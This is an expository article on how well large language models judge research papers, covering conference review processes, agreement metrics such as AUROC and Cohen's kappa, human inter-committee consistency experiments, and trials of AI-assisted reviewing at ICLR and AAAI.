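# Large language models as judges of research quality: how reliable their verdicts on papers are

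## What it means for a model to judge a paper

Scientific journals and conferences use peer review to choose what to publish. The editors or organisers send a submitted paper to a few researchers in the same field, who comment on it and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Researchers have begun to ask large language models to review papers too. A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, then trained further to follow instructions. Given a paper and a request for a review, it generates the review one word or fragment at a time, as it does any other text.

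Large language models can write something that looks like a review. Whether they can tell a good paper from a weak one is a separate question, and testing it requires some agreement on what "good" means and how to count correct and incorrect verdicts.

### How a conference reaches a decision

Many of the experiments draw on the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that, unusually, publishes its reviews and rejected submissions as well as its accepted papers. Georgantas (2026) points out in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* that a venue that publishes only accepted papers cannot support claims about how a model treats rejected ones.

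The ICLR guide for reviewers asks them to determine whether a submission brings enough value to the community and contributes new knowledge. Each reviewer summarises the paper, lists its strong and weak points, recommends acceptance or rejection with reasons, puts questions to the authors, and gives an overall rating. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) reproduces the six-step rating scale used in 2026: 0 is a strong reject, 2 a reject, 4 marginally below the acceptance threshold, 6 marginally above it, 8 an accept, and 10 a paper that the conference should highlight. There is no 5, so a reviewer has to rate the paper either above or below the threshold.

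The authors then answer the reviews (the "rebuttal") and may revise the paper, and the reviewers may change their ratings. An area chair, who oversees a batch of submissions, leads the discussion and, according to ICLR's guide for area chairs, writes a meta-review that recommends acceptance or rejection. ICLR instructs senior area chairs to even out the standards between area chairs and consult the program chairs on the hardest cases. The decision is therefore not a simple average of the ratings. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, tells its area chairs in *Refining the Review Cycle* that their judgement in combining the reviews "largely determines our program". Most accepted papers at ICLR become posters, and a few become talks, or "orals".

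ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews for its 2026 round. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers, and the organisers turned away 779 for breaking procedural or content rules. Of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, ICLR accepted 5,355 and rejected 8,408. The official acceptance rate of 27.4% is a share of all valid submissions; among papers that received a decision, the rate was about 39%. Any test of a model has to account for these base rates, because a judge who rejected all 13,763 papers unread would have matched the conference's decisions 61% of the time.

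### The written review and the verdict

A reviewer produces a written review and a verdict. The review contains a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions. A verdict is any judgement of the paper's quality that someone can check against an outcome, such as a score, a recommendation to accept or reject, or a choice of the better of two papers.

The text of a review and its verdict can vary independently. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that two reviews can reach the same recommendation while naming entirely different problems. Two reviewers may also list the same weaknesses but disagree about whether they justify rejecting the paper. Nearly every paper lacks some comparison or leaves some assumption untested, so a model can accurately make this kind of complaint about both the best submission and the worst. To tell them apart,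 the model must weigh the complaint against what the paper achieves. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez note that a fluent and well-organised review does not show that the model's judgement agrees with that of experts.

Written reviews and verdicts are therefore tested differently. To test a written review, Kim and colleagues have specialists judge, for each criticism, whether it is correct, then whether it is significant, then whether the evidence offered for it is sufficient. A review could pass on every point and still misjudge the paper as a whole. To test verdicts, an experimenter needs many papers with known outcomes, and checks whether the better papers tend to get better scores.

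Researchers disagree about which test matters more. Georgantas argues for the verdict, because a score can be used to sort a queue or flag a submission for a second look. This use of scores, to decide which papers get human attention first without settling their fate, is called triage. Kim and colleagues reply in effect that authors can't learn from agreement on the verdict whether the criticisms they receive are sound. That is a good reason to study the text of reviews, as most earlier research did. But the text can't substitute for the verdict, because a model could make sound criticisms of every paper and still be useless for sorting them.

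Some forms of verdict can be converted into others. A score becomes an accept-or-reject decision once somebody sets a cut-off, and two scores give a choice between two papers unless they tie. Many such choices can produce a ranking. Choosing directly between two papers is easier in one respect than scoring them, because it does not require knowing what a 6 means at ICLR. But an editor cannot tell from a ranking alone how many of the papers are good enough.

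### What a verdict is checked against

Human ratings offer the closest comparison, because the model and the reviewers can answer the same question on the same scale. Experimenters usually average each paper's ratings, which cancels some of the reviewers' individual quirks. The average is still the opinion of a handful of people, who often disagree and may share a blind spot. Ratings also depend on when in the review process they are recorded. In 2026, after someone leaked the identities of authors and reviewers and reports of threats and collusion followed, ICLR reset every score to its value before the rebuttal and assigned new area chairs. That year's ratings therefore record what reviewers thought before the authors answered them, whereas the decisions take the later discussion into account.

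The accept-or-reject decision is a cleaner target, but it depends on more than the paper. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) lists the steps that precede it: the submission, first reviews, rebuttal, revised paper, revised reviews and meta-review. A model that reads only the submission has to predict the decision without most of this material. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez add that decisions reflect limits on capacity and criteria particular to the conference. Georgantas reads rejection as "weak relative to the venue bar", so a rejected paper is not necessarily weak overall. The decision also does not distinguish a paper that narrowly missed from a hopeless one.

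Later citations show whether other researchers used a paper, which reviewers can only guess. But citations take years to accumulate, and their rates differ between fields. A well-known author or fashionable topic attracts citations whatever the paper's merits, and researchers also cite papers to refute them.

An experimenter can avoid relying on anyone's opinion by planting an error in a paper and comparing the model's verdicts on the two versions, since the version with the error is indisputably worse. This test is narrow, because a model might detect a reversed sign in an equation but be unable to judge whether the theorem was worth proving.

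Agreement with any outcome counts as judgement only if it comes from the content of the paper. A model may have seen the decision in its training data, or the file may carry the authors' names or the formatting of a final, accepted version. Such information is called leakage, and it can make a poor judge look like a good one. A related doubt arises even without leakage. Langfeldt, Aksnes and Karlstrøm (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, hold that a model is guessing a quality score, not evaluating the research, if the title and abstract are enough to produce it. This standard is strict, since an experienced editor also learns a good deal from an abstract, but a score based on the abstract cannot depend on whether the paper's proof works.

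### Ten papers and a cut-off

Suppose a venue accepts four papers and rejects six, and a model scores all ten from 1 to 10 without knowing the decisions.

- Accepted papers: 8, 6, 6, 5
- Rejected papers: 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3

The accepted papers tend to score higher. The usual measure of this tendency is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of accepted papers that score above it against the share of rejected papers that do. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half.

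Four accepted and six rejected papers make 24 pairs. The accepted paper with an 8 wins all six of its pairs. The two accepted papers with a 6 each win five and tie one, for 5.5 points each. The accepted paper with a 5 wins three, ties two and loses one, for 4 points. The total is 21, and 21/24 gives an AUROC of 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering would give 1. Changing the ratio of accepted to rejected papers does not by itself change the AUROC. If there were twelve rejected papers, with each score appearing twice as often as before, it would still be 0.875.

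Suppose now that the venue accepts every paper with a score of 6 or more. The model accepts three of the four papers it should, an accept recall of 0.75, and rejects five of the six it should, a reject recall of 0.83. It judges eight of the ten papers correctly, so its accuracy is 0.80. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two recalls, is 0.79.

Plain accuracy flatters a judge who leans towards the commoner answer. The textbook chapter *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* illustrates the problem with an observer who always answers "No", and who therefore seems to agree with a colleague who answers "No" often. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

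κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the venue and the model each accept 40% of the papers. Two independent judges with that acceptance rate would both accept a paper 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and both reject it 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.58. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

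The same ten scores yield very different decisions if the cut-off moves.

| Accept at or above | Papers accepted | Accept recall | Reject recall | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.875 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.875 |

With the cut-off at 4, the model accepts every paper except the one with a score of 3. Its accuracy is 0.50, lower than the 0.60 it would get by rejecting all ten papers. Changing the cut-off doesn't change how the model orders the papers, so a model can order papers well and still make poor decisions about which to accept.

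In practice, the cut-off often stays fixed while the scores shift. If every paper gets two more points and the cut-off stays at 6, the model again accepts nine papers out of ten. This overall harshness or generosity is called severity. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) measure it as the average amount by which a model's scores exceed the human ones, and they assess a model's ordering separately from the decisions that follow from it. Severity is easier to correct than a bad ordering, which no choice of cut-off can fix. To correct severity, one can choose the cut-off so that the model rejects the same share of papers as the venue. As Huang and Zhou say, though, that requires knowing the share, which a working system would have to estimate.

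The base rate also affects how often a model's "accept" is correct. Konan and colleagues test on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, so that a judge who always rejects gets only 50%. On such a sample, a model with the recalls in the table's first row would be right in 82% of its acceptances. If the venue accepted only 27.4% of submissions, the same model would be right in 63% of them, because there would be more rejected papers for it to accept by mistake.

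### Agreement between scores

When the outcome is a rating rather than one of two groups, experimenters mostly report Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each score with its rank and runs from -1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Suppose reviewers rank five papers A, B, C, D, E and a model ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four papers are one place off, and the correlation is 0.8. Like AUROC, it ignores severity, so adding two points to every score a model gives doesn't change it.

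The intraclass correlation measures how closely repeated ratings of the same papers agree. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, describe reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things rated, with the rest being error. They call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. The coefficient has several versions, which can give very different figures for the same data. Some measure the reliability of a single rater and others that of the mean of several raters, and the figure for the mean is normally higher because individual errors partly cancel. Versions also differ in whether they measure consistency, which a constant gap between two raters doesn't affect, or absolute agreement, which such a gap lowers. If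 a second judge gives each of the ten papers exactly two points more than the first, the single-rater coefficient is 1 for consistency and 0.49 for absolute agreement.

The raters may be different reviewers, or one model that scores the same paper more than once. In the second case the coefficient measures run-to-run reliability, not good judgement, since a model could give each paper the same wrong score on every run and be perfectly repeatable. Koo and Li warn that a low value may also reflect a lack of variety in the sample, and a set of papers all close to the acceptance threshold will make almost any judge look unreliable.

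Calibration applies when the model states a probability. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred papers a 70% chance of acceptance, about seventy should be accepted. Konan and colleagues measure calibration by the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. They do not compute it for models that return ratings, because a rating of 8 out of 10 doesn't mean the paper has an 80% chance of acceptance. A well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell papers apart. If four of ten papers are accepted, a forecaster who gave each of the ten a 40% chance would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5.

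## How far human reviewers agree with each other, and with one AI score

Anyone who tests a model against human decisions needs to know how much those decisions depend on the paper and how much on who reviewed it. NeurIPS has measured this twice by having two committees judge the same submissions.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, which the two ran as program chairs in 2014. Two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, with at least three reviewers per paper on each committee. Cortes and Lawrence assigned reviewers to the committees at random, and area chairs by hand so that each committee had the expertise it needed. Authors wrote a separate rebuttal to each committee, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee did. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary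 as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on a larger repeat in 2021.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of decisions that differed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49.4% | 50.6% |
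| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

About half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee, which is still better than chance. Cortes and Lawrence calculate that two committees choosing at random, at an acceptance rate of 23.5%, would share only 23.5% of their accepted papers and agree on about 64% of all decisions. The real committees agreed on 74% and 77% of decisions, mostly because they rejected the same papers. The estimate of one half is uncertain for 2014 because it is based on so few acceptances. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept between 38% and a little over 60% of the papers the first one accepted.

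They also looked for the source of the disagreement by splitting each of about 6,000 ratings into the part that a paper's reviewers share, the reviewer's overall severity, and an opinion particular to that reviewer and paper. With severity removed, the shared part and the individual opinion accounted for almost equal amounts of the variation (1.28 and 1.27 in the model's units). When they simulated a conference with three such reviewers per paper, a second committee accepted only about 62% of the papers that the first had accepted. Ordinary differences of opinion are therefore enough to produce much of the inconsistency, even if no reviewer is careless.

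### The best possible prediction of a decision

If the same paper can receive either decision, no predictor can be right every time, however well it judges papers. Konan and colleagues estimate this limit on accuracy from the 2021 experiment.

Suppose each paper has some probability p of acceptance, taken over all the committees that might have judged it, and two committees decide independently. They disagree if the first accepts and the second rejects, or the reverse, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Konan and colleagues take the average of p to be 0.26, the conference's acceptance rate, and the average disagreement to be 0.23. Writing E for an average over papers:

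2E[p] − 2E[p²] = 0.23, so E[p²] = (0.52 − 0.23)/2 = 0.145

These two averages determine the variance of p between papers. The committees would disagree on 38% of papers if every paper had the same 26% chance of acceptance, and on none if each paper's outcome were certain. The experiment lies between these extremes, with a variance of 0.145 − 0.26², or about 0.077.

To calculate the best possible accuracy from the mean and variance, Konan and colleagues have to assume a shape for the whole distribution. They choose the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The curve with the right mean and variance is approximately Beta(0.39, 1.10), in which a large group of papers has almost no chance of acceptance and few are close to certain of it. An ideal predictor, given each paper's acceptance probability p, would predict "accept" whenever p exceeded 0.5. It would be right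 with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, which averages 83.3%. On a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, the best cut-off drops to 0.26 and the accuracy to 80.2%.

The ideal predictor's 83% is only nine points above the 74% that a judge would score by rejecting every paper. It is higher than the 77% of decisions on which the two human committees agreed because chance affects a second committee's decisions but not the ideal predictor's. A model could therefore, in principle, predict a committee's decisions better than another committee does.

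Konan and colleagues call the estimate loose and use it only as a soft reference point. One reason is the assumed shape. Very different sets of papers would produce the same two averages:

- Suppose 51% of papers are certain rejects, 3% are certain accepts and 46% are coin tosses. The best possible accuracy is 77%.
- Suppose 83% of papers have a 13% chance of acceptance and 17% have an 87% chance. The best possible accuracy is 87%.

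The experiment can't tell these apart, because each paper had only two committees.

The inputs are uncertain too. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, points out that 118 of the 882 papers were withdrawn, so the committees had no chance to disagree about them. On the remaining 764, the committees disagreed 26.6% of the time and accepted 26.2%. The same beta model then gives a ceiling of about 81%, or 76% on a balanced sample. NeurIPS 2021 also differs from ICLR 2025 and 2026. Huang estimates from public ratings that two ICLR 2025 committees of four would disagree on 24% of papers, but the same method underestimated the NeurIPS 2021 rate, at 21.9%, so the true ICLR rate may well be higher. The ceiling for a model tested on a balanced sample is therefore probably about 76% to 80%, and the 68% that Konan and colleagues' own model reached on ICLR papers looks better against that than against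 100%.

### One AI score against one reviewer

A model's ratings raise the same problem as its accept-or-reject decisions. One example is the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free website that reviews papers for their authors. According to Jiang and Ng's *Tech Overview*, the system converts the paper to text, searches the web for related work, and summarises the most relevant papers from arXiv, a public archive of research papers. A language model then writes a review from the paper and these summaries.

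Jiang and Ng also had the system rate each paper by scoring seven qualities: originality, importance of the question, support for the claims, soundness of the experiments, clarity of the writing, value to other researchers, and how well the paper explains its relation to earlier work. A linear regression combines the seven scores into one rating, using the weights that best reproduce human ratings. Jiang and Ng drew 300 submissions at random from ICLR 2025 and dropped three that had no ratings. They fitted the weights on 150 papers and tested the result on the other 147.

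The AI score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with one human reviewer's rating, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers' ratings. Jiang and Ng say this suggests that the system is "approaching human-level performance".

The meaning of 0.42 depends on how noisy the other rating in the comparison is. Suppose each rating is the sum of a signal shared by all reviewers of the paper and an independent error particular to each reviewer. Because reviewers share only the signal, the correlation between two of them is the product of each one's correlation with it. If two equally good reviewers correlate at 0.41, each correlates √0.41, or 0.64, with the signal.

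The AI's 0.42 is likewise a product: its own correlation with the signal multiplied by the reviewer's 0.64. Dividing gives 0.42/0.64, or 0.66. The AI score is therefore about as close to the signal as one reviewer is. (The product rule is exact for ordinary correlations and only approximate for rank correlations.)

A conference does not rely on one reviewer, though. The Spearman–Brown formula, which *SCRIBE* (2026) uses to project how reliable human ratings would be with more raters, gives the reliability of an average of n ratings:

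n × 0.41 / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.41)

For four reviewers, the reliability of the average score is 1.64/2.23, or 0.74, and its square root is 0.86. On these assumptions, the AI (0.66) matches one reviewer (0.64) but falls well short of a panel of four. By the same formula, it is equivalent to about 1.1 reviewers.

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) rightly notes that low agreement among reviewers limits the agreement any model can reach, so a weak correlation need not mean a weak model. But the limit is the square root of the reliability, not the reliability itself (0.41 here), as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) explains for another kind of rating. A perfect judge of the signal that reviewers share would therefore correlate 0.64 with a single ICLR reviewer, well above the AI's 0.42.

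The same AI score should also correlate more strongly with the average of several reviewers than with a single reviewer. If the AI correlates 0.66 with the signal and the average of four reviewers correlates 0.86 with it, the two should correlate 0.66 × 0.86, or about 0.57. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) tested a different system on 50 ICLR papers and found that the best of three models had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the average human rating. That is close to 0.57, but with only 50 papers it is rough support at best. Most of the difference between this 0.60 and Jiang and Ng's 0.42 could come from averaging the human ratings rather than from a better system.

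### Why one human rating predicts the decision better

Jiang and Ng also used both kinds of score to predict which papers ICLR accepted. One human rating had an AUROC of 0.84, and the AI score had 0.75. The AI did worse here even though it agrees with reviewers as well as they agree with each other. Jiang and Ng explain that the area chairs based their decisions partly on the human rating, which gave it an advantage.

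This advantage can be large even when ratings contain no information about the papers. Suppose four reviewers rated each paper at random, without opening it, and the area chair accepted the 32% of papers with the highest average ratings. If the ratings followed a bell curve, any one reviewer's rating would still predict the decision with an AUROC of about 0.74.

The same arithmetic, applied to the correlations that Jiang and Ng measured, explains nearly all of the gap. Suppose that ICLR had accepted the top 32% of papers by the average of four ratings, and that any two ratings correlated at 0.41. A reviewer on the panel would then have an AUROC of about 0.86. A hypothetical fifth reviewer, equally good but with no say in the decision, would have 0.76, and the AI would have 0.77. Jiang and Ng's actual figures for the panel reviewer and the AI are slightly lower, as expected, because area chairs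 do more than average the ratings. The AI should be compared with the fifth reviewer, since neither influences the decision.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compares how well human and AI ratings predicted decisions when area chairs could see both. A detector had flagged about a fifth of the official ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. On 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI review, the average human rating predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for the average AI rating. The human average had an advantage because it presumably combined more reviews on most of these papers. The result counts against the AI reviews, but it does not isolate the quality of their judgments.

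### What the correction takes for granted

With only 147 papers, a correlation of 0.42 could easily come from a true value anywhere between about 0.28 and 0.54, so the difference between 0.42 and 0.41 is not meaningful. An AI score described as "about as good as one reviewer" could be clearly worse or clearly better than one.

Reviewers' errors aren't independent. ICLR reviewers see each other's ratings and may change their own. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues note in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) that the conference's public website displays only the final ratings. Jiang and Ng's human ratings were therefore probably final ones. Kargaran and colleagues had saved the earlier ratings for 2024 and 2025, and found that a reviewer's first rating and the other reviewers' ratings best predicted how the reviewer's rating later changed.

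Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, measured the effect on agreement. Among ICLR 2025 papers that stayed in the process, two reviews of the same paper correlated 0.15 before the rebuttal and discussion, and 0.33 afterwards. (Jiang and Ng's 0.41 is higher probably because their sample kept withdrawn papers that had ratings. Those papers are mostly weak ones, and including them makes the papers easier to tell apart.)

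More than half of the final agreement therefore appeared after reviewers had seen each other's opinions and the authors' answers. Some of it may be real learning, since a good rebuttal can correct a reviewer's mistake. Arbuzov and colleagues tested how much could arise without any learning. They simulated rating changes that depended only on a reviewer's first rating and its distance from the others. Agreement still rose, from 0.15 to 0.26, while the selection got worse: the share of chosen papers that truly belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. ("Truly" here refers to the quality built into the simulation.)

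Arbuzov and colleagues note that in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. If discussion had mainly helped reviewers see what was in the paper, it should have made the two committees agree more, but it hardly did.

This matters for the AI, which took no part in the discussion and cannot have picked up an agreement that was peculiar to one panel. With independent errors, the averages of two separate ICLR panels of four would correlate 0.74. The NeurIPS committees, which by Huang's count usually had four reviewers per paper, managed only 0.59. Suppose two ICLR panels would do no better. The part of a rating that really carries over to other reviewers then makes up about 33% of the variation instead of 41%, and the estimates change:

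| Correlation with the signal | If errors are independent | If ICLR panels agree only as well as NeurIPS committees |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| AI score | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Average of four reviewers | 0.86 | 0.77 |

In the right-hand column, the AI is better than one reviewer and close to a panel. That column is too weak a basis for saying that the AI equals a panel, because it uses a number from a different conference and year and treats everything specific to a panel as noise. But it does show that the conclusion that the AI matches one reviewer, not a panel, depends heavily on how much reviewers learn from rebuttals and discussion, which we can't determine from public ratings.

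Other errors that the AI shares with human reviewers would make its score look more reliable than it is. Jiang and Ng chose their weights to reproduce human ratings. If reviewers tend to overrate polished writing or a fashionable topic, the regression can learn to do so too, and the resulting agreement will count as signal. Combining several AI scores is also unlikely to help as much as adding human reviewers, because AI reviewers' ratings correlate far more with each other than with human ratings (0.49 versus 0.15 in Baumann and colleagues' data).

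Koo and Li's warning about samples with little variety applies to ICLR. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the correlation between two first-round readings of the same ICLR paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. Fewer papers got clearly high ratings and more clustered around the acceptance threshold, but reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before, at least up to 2025. An unchanged model could easily correlate less with the 2027 reviewers than with the 2023 ones, so correlations from different years are not directly comparable.

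### Agreement without correctness

So far "signal" has meant whatever reviewers have in common, which may include a shared mistake. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, and whose decisions would therefore match perfectly but be worthless. They add that if a conference is going to make errors, it may be better for them to vary, so that it doesn't reject the same kind of good paper every time.

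Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 scores with citations seven years later. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting strong ones.

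The conclusion is plausible, but a weaker one could also explain the numbers. The conference had selected the accepted papers for their high scores, so those scores vary less, which lowers any correlation. Perhaps more telling, other answers from the same reviewers correlated more strongly with these papers' citations than the overall rating did. The correlation was 0.16 for a yes-or-no question about potential impact and 0.25 for the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect this confidence reflects how clearly the paper is written. If so, the overall rating left out something that mattered to later readers, and a model trained to copy that rating would probably leave it out too.

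Nihar Shah, a computer scientist who studies peer review, raised a broader objection in a talk at a NeurIPS event, *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025). Shah argued that past review scores are subjective and biased, and that predicting them may not serve the purposes of peer review, such as keeping published research sound. The objection applies to every correlation with human ratings, including the corrected ones. If four reviewers miss a fatal error and a model catches it and rates the paper low, the model's agreement with the reviewers will fall.

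## Why research has tested written reviews more than verdicts

Two papers that appeared about a month apart in 2026 give opposite accounts of what earlier research had tested. Georgantas says almost all evaluations of AI reviewing judge the text of the review. Kim and colleagues say these evaluations have focused on whether AI verdicts match human ones. Neither paper counts the studies, and each describes earlier research as lacking the kind of experiment it reports.

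Predicting the verdict is the older line of work. Konan and colleagues trace it to 2011, when researchers relied on signals such as vocabulary and citation data. *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (2018) asked researchers to predict from a draft whether a conference would accept it, and from a review's text how the paper scored on qualities such as novelty. According to *Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026), PeerRead helped start a wave of research that treated acceptance as an ordinary classification problem.

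Researchers once had little choice in what to test, because software could not write a credible review. In *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey of the field, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write that this changed around 2023, when language models began to read whole manuscripts and review them. Researchers then needed ways to grade the reviews, which Wu and colleagues sort into four kinds: ratings by people, overlap with human reviews, ratings by another language model, and tests of a single aspect such as clarity. They put the prediction of scores and decisions in an appendix, as a "proxy" for the abilities a good reviewer needs. A survey for medical editors, *The role of large language models in the peer-review process*, has only two categories, the quality of generated reviews and the detection of planted errors.

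It would be hard to count studies of written reviews and studies of verdicts separately, because many projects test both. Konan and colleagues list the system DeepReview under both acceptance prediction and review generation. The benchmark *Re2* (2025) measures how accurately models predict acceptance and how closely their reviews resemble human ones.

Georgantas is right about a narrower kind of test, because before 2026 researchers had rarely compared scores from a general-purpose model, not trained on past decisions, with the outcomes of both accepted and rejected papers. The large conference trials have also focused on written reviews.

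### Easy comparisons and missing rejections

The overlap between a model's review and a human's is easy to compute. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order and compares its length with that of each text. Suppose a human reviewer writes "The experiments are convincing" and a model writes "The experiments are unconvincing". The sentences share three words out of four and score 0.75, although they point to opposite verdicts.

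Another measure, BERTScore, uses a language model to match words by meaning but has a similar weakness. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) cites a test that compared AI reviews with human reviews of a different paper. The mismatch lowered BERTScore by only 1.79 to 2.63 points, so much of the score must come from sounding like a review.

An influential early experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues compared GPT-4's individual comments, rather than its verdicts, with those of human reviewers. GPT-4 reviewed 3,096 papers from Nature-family journals and 1,709 ICLR submissions, and the researchers then used it to extract each comment and find human comments that made the same point. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* gives the overlap as 31% for the journals and 39% for ICLR, very close to the overlap between two human reviewers.

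Matching accept-or-reject calls are easier to count than overlap between written reviews, but one reason fewer studies test verdicts is that the papers are harder to get. Researchers can measure overlap using published papers with public reviews, whereas a test of verdicts also needs rejected papers, which few venues release. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* had to leave rejected papers out of its *Nature Communications* sample for this reason, and that journal's reviews carry no numerical scores either. Kim and colleagues could not have tested accept-or-reject calls, because all 82 of their papers had been published in *Nature* or its sister journals.

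Journal studies of verdicts therefore tend to depend on an editor's cooperation. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, Moshirfar, Han and colleagues (2026) used 300 manuscripts from three ophthalmology journals that shared one editor. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Gemini whether to accept each manuscript, request minor or major revisions, or reject it.

Kim and colleagues also object to testing verdicts on principle, calling agreement with human decisions a fragile benchmark because two committees so often disagree about which papers to accept. This is a fair warning, but human reviews are an equally unreliable reference for testing text. In Kim and colleagues' data, a second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points that a first had raised, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1%. A model that made only valid criticisms could score badly on overlap because the human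 reviewers wrote about something else. Noise is a reason to interpret both kinds of test with care, and it doesn't favour testing text over testing verdicts.

### Feedback that needs no decision

A better reason to study written reviews is that authors and reviewers can use them even if nobody trusts the model's verdict. Wu and colleagues think most current systems lean towards gatekeeping, and they want more work on systems that help authors improve their papers.

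Conferences have run trials on this basis. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, offered authors feedback from a Google Research tool in January 2026, before the submission deadline. The tool commented on about 4,500 papers. Because only the authors could see the comments, a model that misjudged a paper's overall quality could do little harm, as long as some of its suggestions were useful.

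Zou and Thakkar's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* describes a randomised experiment that ICLR ran with its reviewers in 2025. A system of several language models read human reviews and suggested how to make them clearer, more informative and more useful to authors. The organisers assigned 22,467 reviews to receive feedback and 22,364 to a control group. The system checked its suggestions before posting them, and 18,946 reviews received some.

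About 27% of the reviewers who got feedback revised their reviews, adding 80 words on average. In blind comparisons, machine-learning researchers judged the revised review better in 89% of cases. Authors in the feedback group wrote rebuttals 48 words longer on average.

Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. Zou and Thakkar consider this consistent with the system's purpose, which was to improve the discussion and not to argue for or against papers. The quality of the decisions could still have changed, because the acceptance rate would have stayed the same if clearer reviews had led area chairs to accept ten stronger papers in place of ten weaker ones. The trial didn't measure how well a model judges papers, because the models were commenting on reviews.

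Going by their names, two newer trials also appear to be about helping reviewers. *Beyond Final Decisions* (2026) cites a "NeurIPS 2026 AI-Assisted Reviewing Experiment". In May 2026, ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for language-technology conferences such as EMNLP, began a trial of a reviewer support tool called REVAS.

### Rules that keep the decision with people

Venues also restrict what reviewers may do with AI. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* recorded the rules of 111 leading venues in May 2026.

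| Rule for reviewers | AI and language-technology conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| AI use prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Some uses allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| Venue runs its own AI-assisted reviewing | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 63 | 48 |

The conferences that allow some uses mostly allow help with language. Of the 18 medical journals in that row, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript to an AI system. Confidentiality rules like these make it harder to test both reviews and verdicts. A rule that only people may judge a paper particularly restricts the testing of verdicts, and it shaped the largest trial so far.

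The trial took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report that each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review. It appeared in the first phase, alongside at least two human reviews. The senior committee members who decided which papers went on to the second phase could read it.

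The system examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The whole run took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating the use of its models.

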